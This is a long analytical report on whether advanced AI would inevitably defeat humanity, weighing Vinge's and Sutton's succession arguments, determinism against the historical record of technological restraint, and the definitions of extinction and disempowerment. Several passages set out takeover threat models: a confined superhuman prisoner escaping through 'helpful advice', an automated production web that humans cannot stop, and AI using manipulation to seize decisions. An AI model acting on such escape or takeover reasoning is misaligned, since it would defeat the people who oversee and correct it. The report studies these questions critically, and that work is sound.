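# Would Advanced AI Inevitably Defeat Humanity? The Arguments for Human Defeat and a Post-Human Era

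## What it would mean for AI to defeat humanity

Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that people will build machines more capable than themselves whatever anyone decides, and that those machines will overpower or displace humanity, after which humans will no longer decide what happens. In their view, the only open question is who leads the transition. Others accept part of this view. Some expect defeat but think people could still prevent it, some think defeat is unlikely, and some would welcome machine successors, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

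In this report, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most of the work that gives power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Human defeat means that AI systems take power from humanity against its will, in a way humanity cannot reverse.

The view bundles four claims:

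1. People will build such AI.
2. It could overpower humanity.
3. It would do so, or would displace humanity without a fight.
4. A post-human era would follow, meaning a period in which the most capable minds, and those that chiefly decide what happens, are no longer human in any familiar sense.

These claims draw on different ideas. The prediction that people will build the machines regardless relies on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. Arguments that AI could win often depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. Whether AI would try to win depends on its goals. The concern here combines misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject, with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons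 to seek resources, influence and their own survival.

A forecast of human defeat assumes that the AI will exist, will be able to win and will try. A forecast of slow displacement does not have to assume that AI could win, because no machine has to overpower anyone if firms and governments hand over one decision after another to machines that do the work better and more cheaply. An argument for precaution alone requires much less. It assumes only that people may well build such AI, that it might be able to win, and that nobody can rule out that it would try.

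A post-human era could also arrive without human defeat. Succession, the passing of the leading role from humans to AI or to heavily augmented humans, might be peaceful. It might also come through intelligence amplification, which raises human ability through tools, brain interfaces or biology and involves no separate machine minds. The conclusion that needs the most support is that the only open question is who leads the transition. It requires all four claims, the first in its strongest form, and a further premise that who leads would change the outcome. That premise is hard to reconcile with a machine that defeats whoever built it.

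### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Talk of AI "eliminating" or "defeating" humanity runs together outcomes that differ in who survives and what the survivors can still do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three:

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of this. So would one that left too few people to reproduce, at least until the last of them died.
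- **Irreversible civilizational collapse**: humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may survive. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions, and a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable.
- **Permanent human disempowerment**: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic means of regaining it. People may remain numerous and prosperous.

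The outcomes can overlap and need not occur in a particular order. Defeat and slow displacement are two routes to disempowerment, and extinction is a more extreme outcome than either.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a similar list of existential catastrophes, but his third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a form with little or no value. Ord defines this category by how good the future is, while Sienicki and Sienicki define theirs by who can steer it. Some of the cases below fit one category but not the other.

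Evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster is not yet evidence for any of the three. In the path Sienicki and Sienicki lay out, a hazardous process must produce real effects, those effects must spread widely, intervention must fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe must follow, and then preservation and recovery must fail too. Each step needs its own argument. A financial collapse or a regional war bears on the early steps but hardly on the last one, because human populations live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can often adapt. Permanence is especially hard to establish, because if survivors have not rebuilt by a given date, that shows only that the disruption has been long.

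A little probability makes the point precise. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let E be the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes given that the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into this. Purely for illustration, suppose P(C) is 20% and Q is 95%: the catastrophe route then contributes one percentage point. Evidence about disasters mostly bears on P(C), so it moves the total very little when Q is close to 1.

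The last term in the formula covers futures without a great disaster, such as a quiet and permanent loss of control. In that case, people hand important decisions to AI, human influence erodes, and eventually there is no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone is not a loss of control, because people constantly delegate while keeping the power to change the goals, overrule the decision or replace the delegate.

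One argument holds that losing control of AI would probably lead to human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. Humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Many large changes to the planet would therefore kill people without hindering machines, and if such changes kept compounding, one of them would probably cross a fatal limit. Critch and Krueger conclude that an arbitrary prepotent system, like an arbitrary planet, would most likely be unsurvivable for humans.

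The weak point in this argument is the word "arbitrary", because developers select systems for their usefulness to living people, not at random. Critch and Krueger also say the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. Still, anyone convinced that AI will take irreversible control has a reason to fear extinction that someone who expects only a disaster does not. The distinction also matters when reading forecasts. Critch and Krueger cite a survey of AI researchers that offered the answer "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", so it is unclear which outcome respondents who chose it had in mind.

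### Hard cases

People could live in comfort and still be unable to change anything. The English writer Samuel Butler expected roughly this in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better in domestication than in their present wild state. If this lasted, it would be full permanent disempowerment, which is compatible with any amount of prosperity. Whether it would also be a dystopia depends on what a comfortable, powerless life is worth. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, note that the answer varies with one's moral theory.

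In Butler's version, though, people might regain their position if they all stopped working at once, because the machines still need humans to build, fuel and repair them. The loss would become permanent once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves, or perhaps once people could no longer live without them.

Rule by a small human group through obedient AI is hard to classify. Most people would have lost all influence, and rulers with machine soldiers and workers may never need anyone's consent again. Yet no AI would have taken power from humanity, and the technology would not be prepotent, because the human rulers could order it to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely influence must be spread before humanity as a whole counts as having it, so their definition does not settle this case.

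The best label is probably human tyranny. In Ord's typology, as the EA Forum contributors explain it, this could be an "enforced" dystopia, one that only some of its inhabitants want. It is neither human defeat nor a post-human era, since humans are still in charge. It could last as long as either, and it would become defeat if the AI stopped obeying and kept the power for itself.

The hardest case is a willing handover that people later regret. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes one. Competing companies adopt software that manages staff, and then software that improves the management software. Companies that insist on human workers lose to faster and cheaper rivals. Average quality of life rises in almost every country. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing gradually begin to trade mainly with one another, until this "production web" can run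 without human input. Auditors cannot follow what it is doing. By the time people are certain that its objectives conflict with their long-term survival, no one can stop it, because its facilities are too secure and people depend on them for basic needs.

No AI seizes anything early in this story, so it does not begin as human defeat. It becomes disempowerment once people can no longer take back control, even though they consented earlier. In the worst version, humans and the automated companies end up in something like a war. If humanity lost, that would also be defeat, because the companies would hold power against people's will at the time.

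Two tests of lost control also give different results for the production-web story. Critch and Krueger ask whether a unanimous humanity could stop the technology. For a long stretch of the story it could, but people fail because they cannot agree on when or how much to slow down. Sienicki and Sienicki use a looser test, which asks whether humanity has *realistic* means of restoring its influence, and by that test it may already have lost control during that period. The looser test is more useful because billions of people never act in perfect agreement, though it is somewhat vague about what counts as realistic.

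### Inevitable in which sense?

Writers who call any of this inevitable may mean it in the absolute sense, that it will happen whatever anyone does. Butler wrote that the machines' eventual supremacy was "simply a question of time" and that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. He did not quite stick to this, because he closed his letter with a call to destroy every machine at once, which would be pointless if nothing could change the result. He then added that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

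In the conditional sense, "inevitable" means that if people build advanced AI, it will defeat humanity. Alan Turing reasoned this way in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", which Critch and Krueger quote. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The passage does not imply that people have to build such machines.

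The third sense is a tendency, meaning that something will happen sooner or later unless someone steadily prevents it. For example, *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, predicts that if civilization continues to prosper, humans will almost inevitably one day have the option of radically enhancing themselves, and that many will explore it "unless forcibly prevented". A ban that held for thirty years would not refute a similar claim about AI defeating humanity, since a single lapse might still be enough to fulfil it.

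Much confusion comes from arguing for one sense and concluding another. If superintelligence would certainly defeat its makers, that is a strong reason not to build it, but it is not evidence that people will build it anyway. Likewise, commercial and military pressure to build powerful AI may support a tendency claim but leave open whether prevention could succeed.

### "Post-human" and "posthuman"

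Humanity+ expects people to choose to become "posthuman", a word that is easily misread. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present human limits, apply it to beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human. The Humanity+ FAQ warns that the word does not refer to just anything that comes after the human era, or imply that humans are gone. Posthumans are usually pictured as enhanced descendants of humans, although the transhumanist definition also allows for wholly artificial minds.

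The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, complains that authors use "posthuman" in very different senses. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (for healthy life, thought or emotion) that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. A person in vigorous health at 170 would qualify, even with an ordinary mind and no political power. A world full of such people would not be in a post-human era if unenhanced humans still governed it, whereas AI rule over unmodified humans would bring one about.

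Human extinction might produce neither a human defeat nor a post-human era. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a far more intelligent organism simply by replicating too fast. If an artificial replicator did the same to humanity and then stopped functioning, no capable minds would remain to begin such an era.

The subtitle of Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did much to popularize the phrase "post-human era", but the worry is older than the electronic computer and appears in Butler's letter of 1863. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also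 wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

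## Two arguments that the human era will end

The best-known argument that people cannot prevent a post-human era is in an essay that Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Sutton gave a shorter argument for much the same conclusion in 2025. Neither man assumes that machines will attack anyone, and each man's argument partly fills a gap in the other's.

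### Vinge's argument

Vinge used the name "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, because he thought people would have to discard their old models of the world at that point. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, does not number his premises, but there are roughly five:

1. Greater-than-human intelligence is possible, and there are several ways to create it.
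2. Once it exists, it will speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence.
3. If people can create it, someone will, because every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage.
4. Nobody can keep such an intelligence confined.
5. Built-in rules would not help. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, and human competition would favour the unrestricted ones.

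He concluded that people can neither prevent the Singularity nor contain it, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it alone, or large networks might achieve it together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He reasonably thought that having several routes made success more likely, but he noted that all except the biological one depend on better hardware. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and hardware progress might level off before anything superhuman appeared. So he was not certain that superhuman intelligence was possible, but he called it inevitable that people would create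 it if they could.

He argues by analogy with evolution that progress will accelerate. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can try out variations in the real world. Humans can run "what-ifs" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way. Good had already described the feedback loop in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which would produce an "intelligence explosion".

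It is unclear how fast this loop would run. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments and factory construction take time however fast an AI thinks. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Vinge's conclusion could hold even if the loop ran slowly and the transition took fifty years. But people would have much more time to react, and his claim that nobody could control the process would be harder to defend.

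The argument depends mostly on its premise about competition. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so compelling. Forbidding advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first." But if a ban covered everyone able to build the technology, and held, no one else could get there first. Judging whether such a ban could hold requires looking at the historical record of restraint, which Vinge did not examine.

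### The prisoner and the dog

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming, but thought people could confine them and safely use their results after examining them. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside. They think a million times more slowly than you do, so one of their days is about 2,700 years for you. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely find a way out. His original version, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, has you escape by giving "helpful advice" that happens to set you free.

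Vinge called this kind of mind, which is like a human mind but faster, "weakly superhuman". By "strong superhumanity" he meant a difference in quality as well as speed. He suggested that speeding up a dog's brain to give it centuries of extra thinking time would probably not produce a single human idea. In the same way, a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that a person could not reach with any amount of time.

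The confinement argument assumes only the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. This makes it more persuasive, because people can see the difficulty without having to imagine an incomprehensible mind. If the prisoner were strongly superhuman, its masters would also not understand its advice well enough to check it.

Even so, the thought experiment does not establish Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". It assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, and that the masters keep him running and act on his advice. His speed is also partly a handicap. If a master takes one minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years by his own clock, and the masters can switch him off during that time. At that pace, he learns about his captors very slowly and can rarely test a plan on them.

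The machine is hard to confine mainly because its masters built it to be useful. Every answer they act on gives it some influence outside its confinement, and a machine that never answers is safe but useless. Some answers are fairly safe to accept because people can check them independently, as a simple program can check a mathematical proof. Advice about running a company or fighting a war is much harder to check. Confinement therefore seems to weaken as people rely on a machine for more kinds of work, but it could still be useful for machines that do only some kinds.

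Vinge's objection to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, is also too broad. Buyers want machines that do what they ask, so an uncontrollable machine would be a poor product however clever it was. Competition should therefore favor some forms of control, chiefly control by the owner. It gives makers much less reason to include rules that protect everyone else, because the owner loses performance and other people get the benefit. Vinge's premise is plausible for these rules. But a machine that lacks them and still obeys its owner is a danger to the public that remains under human control.

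### The forecast and the avalanche

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years predicting success within thirty years. To avoid setting another moving deadline, Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His abstract more boldly predicted that people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023.

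As of December 2026, no AI system surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but AI has come close very quickly in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in May 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do.

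Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans vary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Sutton expects a longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* gives his earlier odds as one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said it might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, Hu (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

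Vinge's window therefore has four years left, and he may be right. That would be impressive for a forecast made in 1993, mostly from trends in hardware. But it would be weak evidence that the event was inevitable, because an event can happen when predicted even if people could have stopped it.

Vinge himself thought people could influence the outcome. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that humans will start this one. They have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make the result less hostile than it might have been. Ski patrols similarly cannot keep snow on a mountain for ever, but they can set off a slide while the slope below is empty.

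However, patrols know roughly where the snow will go, while Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. His other views make this problem worse. If people must discard their models of the world at the Singularity, they have little basis for predicting which starting conditions would lead to a good outcome. He had also rejected confinement and built-in rules, the most obvious conditions to choose. He found intelligence amplification most promising but was not sure it was safer.

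### Sutton's argument

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, asked him about AI succession. He replied with a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
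2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that there will be succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", and added that some possible outcomes are good and some bad. Patel agreed with all four steps and the conclusion, but worried more about what kind of succession it would be.

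The lack of a unified humanity matters because a united one might decide not to build superintelligence, or not to let it take over. Sutton's claim that humanity is not unified is obviously true today, but it does not show that countries could never agree on this one matter while disagreeing about everything else. Sutton is also not a neutral observer. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid centralized control based on fear or safety and to seek decentralized cooperation. He is therefore recommending the same absence of central control that he elsewhere treats as a fixed feature of the world.

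His claims about research depend less on current technology than most AI forecasts do. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that the use of language, which large language models have mastered, is about 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. He thinks the rest will need different methods, so a stall in language models would not be evidence against him. Almost nothing else that happens in the near term would count against him either, because he says "eventually" and sets no deadline.

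### Neither argument implies human defeat

Sutton's steps could all be true without humanity being defeated. Suppose that over several generations, people adopt brain implants that make them far more intelligent. The most heavily augmented gain most of the wealth and political power through ordinary careers and elections, while people without implants live comfortably but have little say. Superintelligence exists, no world government stopped it, and the most intelligent beings have the power, as Sutton predicted. But no AI has taken anything from humanity against its will.

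The same story counts against reading Vinge as predicting a violent end, since close links between people and computers were one of his four routes. He described physical extinction as one possibility among several. Five years later he restated his position in a message that the economist Robin Hanson passed on to an email list (*Singularity*, 1998). He said only that superhuman intelligence seems "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for some years, and that people would be less able to understand the resulting progress than past advances. He wrote that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted!"

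AI could also gain the leading role without force. In the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one contributor points out that humans might gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights. Sutton does not expect a grim outcome for people. When a Sequoia Capital interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he said he did not think that was true at all.

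To establish that AI would defeat humanity, either argument would also have to show that AI, rather than augmented humans, would take the leading role, and that it could and would do so by force. Neither Vinge nor Sutton argues for all of this.

### Do the most intelligent things gain power?

Sutton's last step is the most distinctive part of his argument, and he gave no separate defence of it in the interview. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose despite opposition, which would make this step true by definition, since the most intelligent agent would get its way. But the earlier steps would then be harder to defend. Researchers might build a system that surpasses everyone at mathematics, engineering and biology but has little ability to prevail over people who resist it, and on this definition that system would not yet be superintelligent.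 To keep one meaning throughout, Sutton needs "intelligence" to mean roughly what AI researchers are trying to build, and then the link to power is a claim about the world that could be false.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, made a related objection in response to a talk by Sutton. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he agreed with many of Sutton's points but objected to equating intelligence with dominance and a place at the top of a hierarchy. He thought this habit influenced much discussion of AI risk.

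Power among humans does not always go to the most intelligent. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not control its use. Sutton noted in the same conversation with Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and the few who do are not the world's best minds. They hold office, command loyalty or own property. Still, differences in intelligence between people are small, and even a genius needs the cooperation of many others. An AI that could do the work of millions might not need it. The human case therefore refutes any general law that power follows intelligence, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the gap in intelligence were very large.

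The large gap between humans and other species is the best evidence for Sutton's argument. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests. Humans did not need to hate any species to displace it. However, intelligence may not be the whole explanation. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that humans differ from other animals only in degree, and that society, culture and language give them big advantages. This is limited comfort, because AI systems can also share what they learn, and Sutton expects people to copy trained agents freely. A more important difference is that people design AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. People will therefore have the chance, at least at first, to influence what AI systems want, test them before release and shut down the ones that misbehave.

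Able agents also often serve less able principals (the people on whose behalf they act). Doctors and lawyers know far more about their work than their clients do. Generals who command armies take orders from elected civilians, and parents devote years to infants who could not force them to do anything. Their motives include affection, professional norms, fear of punishment, and fear of losing the client to a rival. These arrangements sometimes fail, as in a military coup or when a regent keeps the throne, but they work often enough to show that more able agents do not automatically take control from their principals.

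It is hard to know how far this carries over to AI. Most such agents are human, other humans of equal ability watch over them, and clients can ask for a second opinion. If every available adviser were a superintelligence, people would need some other reason to trust the second opinion, such as good evidence about the advisers' motives.

Sutton's argument would be stronger if it explained how intelligence would lead to power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* offers one explanation. It argues that when AI is much better at making decisions, people will hand over most decisions in which competence matters, much as human driving may become rare once it is a disadvantage. AI systems will also be able to use manipulation to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. Vinge's premise about rules would help too. If loyal machines are always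 less able than unrestricted ones, and competition favours the unrestricted ones, the loyal machines will disappear. The most serious form of the argument therefore combines Sutton's link between intelligence and power with Vinge's reason why people could not keep that power in check.

Even this supports a tendency, and Sutton concluded that succession is sure to happen. Time can sometimes turn a tendency into a near-certainty. Let pₖ be the chance that humans permanently lose the leading role in decade k, given that they still had it when the decade began. The chance that they keep it for n decades is

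(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the risk of losing the leading role is a constant 5% per decade, a figure chosen for illustration, humanity's chance of keeping it falls to about 8% after 50 decades and eventually approaches zero. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves every decade, because people learn how to control AI or agree on limits, the chance of keeping the role forever is about 90%. Succession is inevitable "over time" only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. The only reason Sutton offered to expect this is that humanity lacks a single point of view.

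### What the two arguments share

Vinge and Sutton agree that superhuman intelligence is achievable, that people will not stop at human level, and that no collective decision will prevent this. They give different reasons for the last point. Vinge thought that rivals would push ahead even if every government was afraid, while Sutton observes that no one is in a position to decide for everybody. Sutton's argument does not depend on Vinge's claims about a rapid runaway or confinement, and would still work if the transition took centuries.

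Some of the people building the technology now share their pessimism about collective decisions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone working at a large AI lab who described superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point" and thought it could only lead to permanent human disempowerment. The words "at this point" suggest that he thought people could once have stopped it, whereas Vinge thought in 1993 that it was already too late.

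## Whether superhuman AI will be built whatever anyone decides

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defend a view much like Vinge's. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue from the history of technology that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They compare civilization to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

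Their prediction is about AI that can do virtually every human job, which would be advanced but not necessarily superintelligent. They expect it to make people much better off, and they do not predict human defeat.

### Simultaneous invention and the missing wheel

Inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

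These examples show that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had lost interest, people would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray lived in a society that rewarded whoever patented one, so the coincidence does not show what happens when a society tries not to invent something. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out the things people could have invented but didn't. For a while, penicillin was nearly one of them. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed a mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

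Barnett and colleagues also compare civilizations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilization had been separate from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet it too had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. On this view, there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so societies that face the same problem end up with the same tools.

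Luke Drago replied the same month in *Technocalvinism*, whose title likens the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who is saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. He accepts that each invention depends on earlier ones, but he thinks people can choose among the inventions within reach and can, for example, build bigger shields without building bigger arrows.

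Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago doubts that explanation because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts.

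Mesoamerica's neglect of the wheel shows that societies don't always adopt the most efficient tool they know of, but it is a poor guide to AI. No city there used carts, so none fell behind its rivals by going without them. Carts came into use once the Spanish arrived with wheels. An isolated society can apparently leave a useful technology unused for centuries, but no country today is isolated from other countries' AI.

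Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, warns in *No True Scotland* against dismissing such cases merely because they are premodern. He considers several ways to define a "real" technological civilization, such as by its monuments, its resilience or its contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds that none gives a principled reason to exclude the awkward cases. He seems right, because the reason to discount the wheel is that no rivals used it, and that would matter just as much in a modern case.

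### Technologies too useful to refuse

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes restrain a technology. They think the United States was able to restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity work about as well and cost nearly as little. They say a true test needs a technology with no substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to stop them. They add that smugglers carried Britain's machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century, and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

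They expect AI to be even harder to refuse, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Any nation that declined to use such machines would quickly fall far behind.

Drago replies that people can create a substitute where none exists. For a long time renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidized it, producers found cheaper ways to make it as they scaled up, and it now competes on cost. He hopes to do the same for AI that assists workers, through personal models and powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while a person with an AI assistant might never match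 a machine that needs no person. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his plan would work.

He also objects that nobody could ever refute the Mechanize view, because its defenders can say that any technology that appears was made inevitable by its advantages, and that any technology that doesn't appear lacked decisive ones. The objection is fair against anyone who judges a technology's importance only afterwards. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning, the obvious test case, appears to be a genuine counterexample, but they reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. That reply does not depend on hindsight, since anyone could have predicted that cloned children would take twenty years to grow up.

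The thesis that people will not forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages is testable. To refute it, a critic would need to find a feasible technology that leaders expected to give them such an advantage but gave up anyway. The thesis is also much narrower than the claim that the whole course of civilization is fixed.

The essay ends by advertising jobs at Mechanize, and Drago finds it odd to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. The recruiting is consistent with the essay's argument, because Barnett and colleagues think people can affect when full automation happens, though not whether it does. But if a small company can hope to speed up full automation, a determined government can probably delay it.

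### When competition leaves no choice

According to a theory called military–economic adaptationism, societies choose their technologies for many reasons, but those that choose badly by military or economic standards tend to lose wars, markets and influence. Competition therefore pushes the survivors towards similar technologies, even if everyone involved had a real choice. Determinism should then be more accurate for large groups of competing states over long periods than for a single laboratory over a few years.

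If this is correct, competition forces a technology on everyone only when those without it suffer badly before they can find an alternative and have nothing else to protect them. A country can safely refuse a weapon if an ally will defend it, or if an agreement reliably binds its rivals too.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article in *World Politics*, supports part of this theory. It finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power in the international system was less concentrated, and it links this to their fear of attack or coercion. The finding is about the speed of adoption, so it cannot show that any particular invention is unavoidable. It does suggest that competitive pressure varies with international politics.

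### The record of restraint

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb, planned a device 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Governments considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

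The nuclear figure only partly weakens the Mechanize argument. Most governments that considered the bomb decided they could do without it, in some cases because an ally's weapons protected them. But other governments still built it. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, persuading most potential builders to hold back would not remove the danger.

Biologists have also restrained themselves. In the 1970s, researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on some of their own work. After a conference at Asilomar in California, they replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or genetic manipulation of humans, though they have no explicit agreement against it and she thinks it would make them more competitive. China imprisoned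 a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

People do not always pursue a technology just because it is valuable. According to Grace, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Some of the cases may show only that the technology was poor. The batteries of early electric cars stored little energy, which seems a likelier reason for the cars' decline than the one Maas gives, that buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous, and it is hard to think of a military use for Teller's bomb that smaller bombs would not serve. Maas agrees that motives are difficult to separate. He adds that real cases are easy to miss, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and people tend to assume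 that a project dropped by a state would never have worked. The collection therefore probably includes some false cases and omits some real ones, and it is hard to tell which error is larger.

Other cases were temporary delays. Geneticists resumed their experiments under the new guidelines, and recombinant DNA became the basis of an industry. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", and private companies have since built much of what it was meant to produce. Such delays are consistent with a tendency claim, but a delay may be enough for people who fear superintelligence, if researchers use the time to learn how to control it. Grace thinks people too readily dismiss a pause as worthless because it cannot last forever.

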